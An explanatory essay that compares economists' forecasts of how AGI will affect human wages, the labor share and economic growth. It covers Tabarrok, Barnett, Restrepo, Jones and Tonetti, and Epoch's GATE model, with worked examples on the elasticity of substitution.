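Tabarrok expects fast growth and good wages together. But tasks that only people can do hold growth back, because more machines cannot speed them up, and they pay well, because anyone who wants the finished product needs the people who do them. So a forecaster who thinks AI will leave much essential work to people should expect good wages and modest growth, while one who thinks AI will replace people everywhere should expect fast growth and worry about wages.

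### Why automation has not made labor worthless so far

In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, Tabarrok starts from the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. He says it has stayed at 50–60% for at least 200 years, even though machines now do almost everything that people did for a living in 1800. He thinks the apparent fall since the 1990s comes from statistics that leave out employers' spending on health care and pensions.

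Automation takes work away from people, but he describes four forces that push the other way:

- Cheaper goods leave people with more to spend on everything else, including things that take a lot of labor. Sometimes they even buy so much more of the automated product that employment in that industry grows. The printing press made each author far more productive, and the number of authors exploded.
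- Automation makes capital more profitable, so firms buy more of it and each worker has more equipment.
- New machines often replace old machines. When tractors replaced horse-drawn plows, food became cheaper without any human task disappearing.
- Somebody has to build and supervise the machines. Automation also leaves labor underused, which gives inventors a reason to find new tasks for it.

Later figures for US private business fit this account until about 2000. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 72% in 2000, while labor's share of income rose from 65% to 67%. By 2023 machines did 81% of tasks, and labor's share had dropped to 58%.

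None of these machines could do everything, whereas AGI could. Tabarrok replies that low-skilled workers have already faced something similar. Over three centuries, population growth, cities and better transport put them in competition with millions of people who were better than them at every task, yet their incomes rose. He credits comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specializing in the work where they give up least. A professor might be faster on an assembly line than the people who work there, but every hour on the line is an hour not spent teaching. AI systems would have limits too, so it would still make sense to leave some work to people.

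### Barnett's model and the fate of horses

Horses presumably had a comparative advantage over engines in something, and most of them still lost their jobs. Comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but not that the weaker side earns enough to eat. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes this point with a standard model. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published it on 24 January 2025, two weeks after Tabarrok's essay. In the model,

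output = A × L^a × K^b

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

A is technology, L is labor and K is capital. The wage is what one more worker adds to output. Because a is below 1, more labor lowers the wage unless technology or capital grows enough to offset it. If AGI can do any job, each AI worker adds to L. With a = 0.6, a hundredfold rise in L with no change in A or K would cut the wage by 84%.

Capital might well lag behind at first. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network would take far longer. Barnett still thinks faster innovation could keep wages up for many years. He is more pessimistic about the long run, because technology cannot improve forever. Even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, AI workers and people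 compete for land and energy, which investment cannot expand. Human wages could then fall toward the cost of running an AI. He guesses a 1 in 3 chance of wages below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

Tabarrok replied in *What About The Horses?* that Barnett's model treats AI and people as perfect substitutes, which requires the same exchange rate between them in every job. If one AI replaces ten programmers, it must also replace ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Engines came close to meeting this condition with horses, because they were better by about the same margin at hauling and plowing. But an AI might do the work of 1,000 programmers and only two economists.

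Tabarrok argues that AI is unlikely to be a perfect substitute for people, since even workers with and without a degree aren't perfect substitutes for each other. Labor economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution (ε), which is infinite for perfect substitutes. Their estimate for high-skilled and low-skilled workers is just under 2.

Tabarrok also expects technology and capital to make people more productive, as tractors did for farmers but not for horses, which could not drive them. He expects people to own the AI systems, so they can spend the proceeds on things that other people make.

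In the second essay, Tabarrok corrects the first. He no longer thinks comparative advantage is the main reason wages rose as the labor force grew. He now attributes the rise to technology and capital growing faster than the number of workers. His case therefore depends on the same race that Barnett describes, although he expects a better result because AI is only a partial substitute for human workers.

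He describes two ways he could be wrong. AI's intelligence might stagnate while robotics advances, which would produce fairly expensive robots that replace people but add little to technology or income. Or people might spend most of their money on something that only AI can make, such as status goods in a virtual world. He thinks both are possible but unlikely.

### What the elasticity does to wages and growth

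A small example shows how much depends on ε. Its numbers are invented and don't come from Tabarrok or Barnett. Suppose an economy has one unit of human labor, H, and its AI labor, M, rises from 100 units to 10,000. Assume for now that nothing else is scarce.

At ε = 2, output is (√H + √M)². At ε = 1, with equal weights, it is √(H × M). At ε = 0.5, it is HM/(H + M). For perfect substitutes, it is H + M. The wage is again what one more unit of human labor would add to output.

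| ε | Output | Human wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 101 → 10,001 | 1 → 1 | 1% → 0.01% |
| 2 | 121 → 10,201 | 11 → 101 | 9% → 1% |
| 1 | 10 → 100 | 5 → 50 | 50% → 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.99 → just under 1 | 0.98 → just under 1 | 99% → 99.99% |

At ε = 0.5, people receive almost all of the income, but output can never pass 1, however many AI workers there are. At ε = 2, wages rise ninefold and output rises 84-fold, so workers get richer but their share of income falls sharply. Tabarrok's figure therefore supports rising wages and fast growth, but not the steady labor share in his first essay. A steady share requires an ε of about 1, or enough new human tasks to offset the decline.

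The example is also favorable to wages because it leaves out capital. Suppose that capital is fixed, as in the worst version of Barnett's short run, and that combined human and AI labor has exponent a. More AI then raises the human wage only if ε is below 1/(1 − a). If a equals the labor share of 50–60% that Tabarrok cites, that limit is between 2 and 2.5, and his estimate of ε, just under 2, is barely below the low end. At a = 0.6, the same hundredfold increase in AI labor raises wages by 56% if ε is 2 and cuts them by 26% if ε is 3.

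Tabarrok goes too far when he writes that more AI "unambiguously" raises what people can produce. If capital lags, the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and people, which nobody has measured. It could be lower than 2, because AI differs from people more than people differ from each other, or higher, because companies build AI specifically to do human work.

### Can cheap copies push wages below subsistence?

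Using an elasticity of 2 also means assuming that AI never fully replaces people at any task. If AI can do every task, its cost limits what people can earn. If Tabarrok's AI that does the work of two economists cost $10 an hour to run, nobody would pay a human economist of the same quality more than $5 an hour. People would still have a comparative advantage in economics, but the most they could earn would fall whenever the AI became cheaper to copy and run. This is the most serious problem for Tabarrok's argument. His reply that AI systems have limits helps only if those limits keep them expensive.

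They might. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, predicts that wages will approach the value of the computing power needed to replace each worker. The Yale economist's long-run model is roughly

output = A × (computing power + labor)

where labor is measured by the computing power that could do the same work. Adding computers does not lower the value of each one, because output rises in proportion. Wages then hold up while the labor share shrinks toward zero, much as in the top row of the table.

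According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo expects average wages to be higher after AGI than before it, as long as computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He also thinks people could keep doing much of today's work because it isn't essential to growth. Computing power might be used for problems like fusion energy instead.

Restrepo's condition doesn't hold for the land and energy Barnett describes, since AI workers can make both more expensive. The same can happen with capital. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that if AI earns more from each machine than people do, it will outbid them for machines. People would then earn only what they can without machines, even if the stock of capital grows quickly. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could go either way, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the kind of technology people develop.

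In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much better off even as wages collapse, because they will have other income, such as returns on investments. That depends on people owning assets or living under a government that redistributes the gains. Tabarrok's point that humans will own the AI systems would hold even if only a few people owned them.

He also expects spending to move toward whatever AI improves least, which is known as the Baumol effect. Google made research much cheaper, but people spend little of the savings on Google itself and more on restaurants and health care. Some customers may also insist on a human waiter or a handmade table. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, published by Forethought, gives reasons to doubt that such tastes would keep the labor share high. Many other goods could stay scarce and compete for the same money.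 Watching a human performer also takes time, and people give up more by spending it that way as the alternatives improve.

### How much can a few human tasks slow growth?

Jones and Tonetti expect people to remain important for decades, and expect this to slow growth. In their model, a machine can replace a person within a task, but the tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution (ε) of 0.3. They call these tasks weak links because the scarcest one limits total output.

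Suppose AI could do some set of tasks without limit and at no cost, and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε))

Software is about 2% of US output, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution (ε) is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Unlimited free cognitive work, assumed here to be a third of the economy, would raise output by about 19% at ε = 0.3 and more than triple it at ε = 0.75. Output would rise further if the displaced workers, who are idle in these calculations, moved into the remaining tasks.

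The two economists then simulate growth as automation spreads through both production and research. They set β at 3, following Bloom and colleagues, so the faster discovery that Tabarrok considers possible would speed up their results. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In May, Jones (2026) presented a newer version of the simulation in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, in which growth in the fast case reaches 13% by 2040.

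In this model, weak links delay explosive growth but prevent it only if they are permanent. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

The historical evidence behind the model is less reliable than its precise figures suggest. To measure past automation, the researchers asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". They find that in private business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

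Jones's stronger evidence is that US income per person has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones applies the same reasoning to jobs. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, so automating it can make the rest more valuable. Jones expects Uber drivers to do worse, because self-driving cars replace nearly everything they do.

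Critics think history is a poor guide to general-purpose AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the model improve all machines at once, whereas companies would aim their research at the most valuable bottlenecks. The model also has no digital workers that firms can multiply through investment. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030. Human labor would then no longer be the limit, even though tasks are poor substitutes for one another (low ε), and the remaining weak links would be things like energy. Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 and disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mostly about when robots will be good enough.

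### Epoch's faster forecast

Epoch AI's GATE model also includes bottlenecks but gives very different results. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world output could grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year once it can do about 50–70%. Firms can keep adding AI workers to automated tasks, while people move to the tasks that are left.

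GATE's default setting corresponds to an ε of about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti use. In their formula, that change alone raises the gain from unlimited cognitive work from 19% to 87%. Investment also matters. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests a constant 20% of output in capital of all kinds, while GATE's recommended spending on AI alone in 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24% of world output.

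Potlogea and Ho do not believe their default forecast that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. They tried three changes to slow growth: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who cannot change tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. They conclude that Baumol effects are weaker than skeptics think, but recommend only moderate confidence in explosive growth.

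Some critics say GATE ignores market power, the robots needed for manual work, and the time technology takes to spread. Others call the model too cautious because it leaves out general productivity growth and a runaway improvement in AI software. The missing delay in adoption is especially important for the 30% result, because GATE counts a task as automated once AI can do it, even if no firm uses AI for it yet. The result shows that a few bottlenecks need not stop a boom, but not how soon better AI would lead to one.

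### Regulation, culture and slow adoption

Regulation and culture, the barriers Tabarrok mentions in discussing σ, can also protect jobs. In *What About The Horses?*, he notes that laws may keep AI out of some industries and help support wages there, although he doesn't want his case to rest on this. A rule that only licensed people may do a job protects their pay but creates a bottleneck for everyone else.

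The formula for weak links gives a rough idea of how much legal limits on AI could hold back growth. Suppose laws keep AI out of a fifth of the economy, while AI does everything else without limit and no workers change jobs. Output would only double if ε is 0.3, but would rise about twelvefold if ε is 0.6, the value GATE uses.

Habits and organizations can also hold growth back. Barnett expects people to hesitate to trust AI with management, which would leave some jobs to humans for a while. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) lists organizational and political change among possible bottlenecks, along with land and natural resources. Jones points out that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a famous 2005 race for them.

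These delays are a good reason to distrust GATE's dates, but a weaker reason to expect even less growth than in Jones and Tonetti's slow case, which already reflects how long firms took to adopt earlier machines. A slow approval process postpones growth, but a permanent requirement that people do some essential task would limit growth in the same way as a task that machines could never learn.
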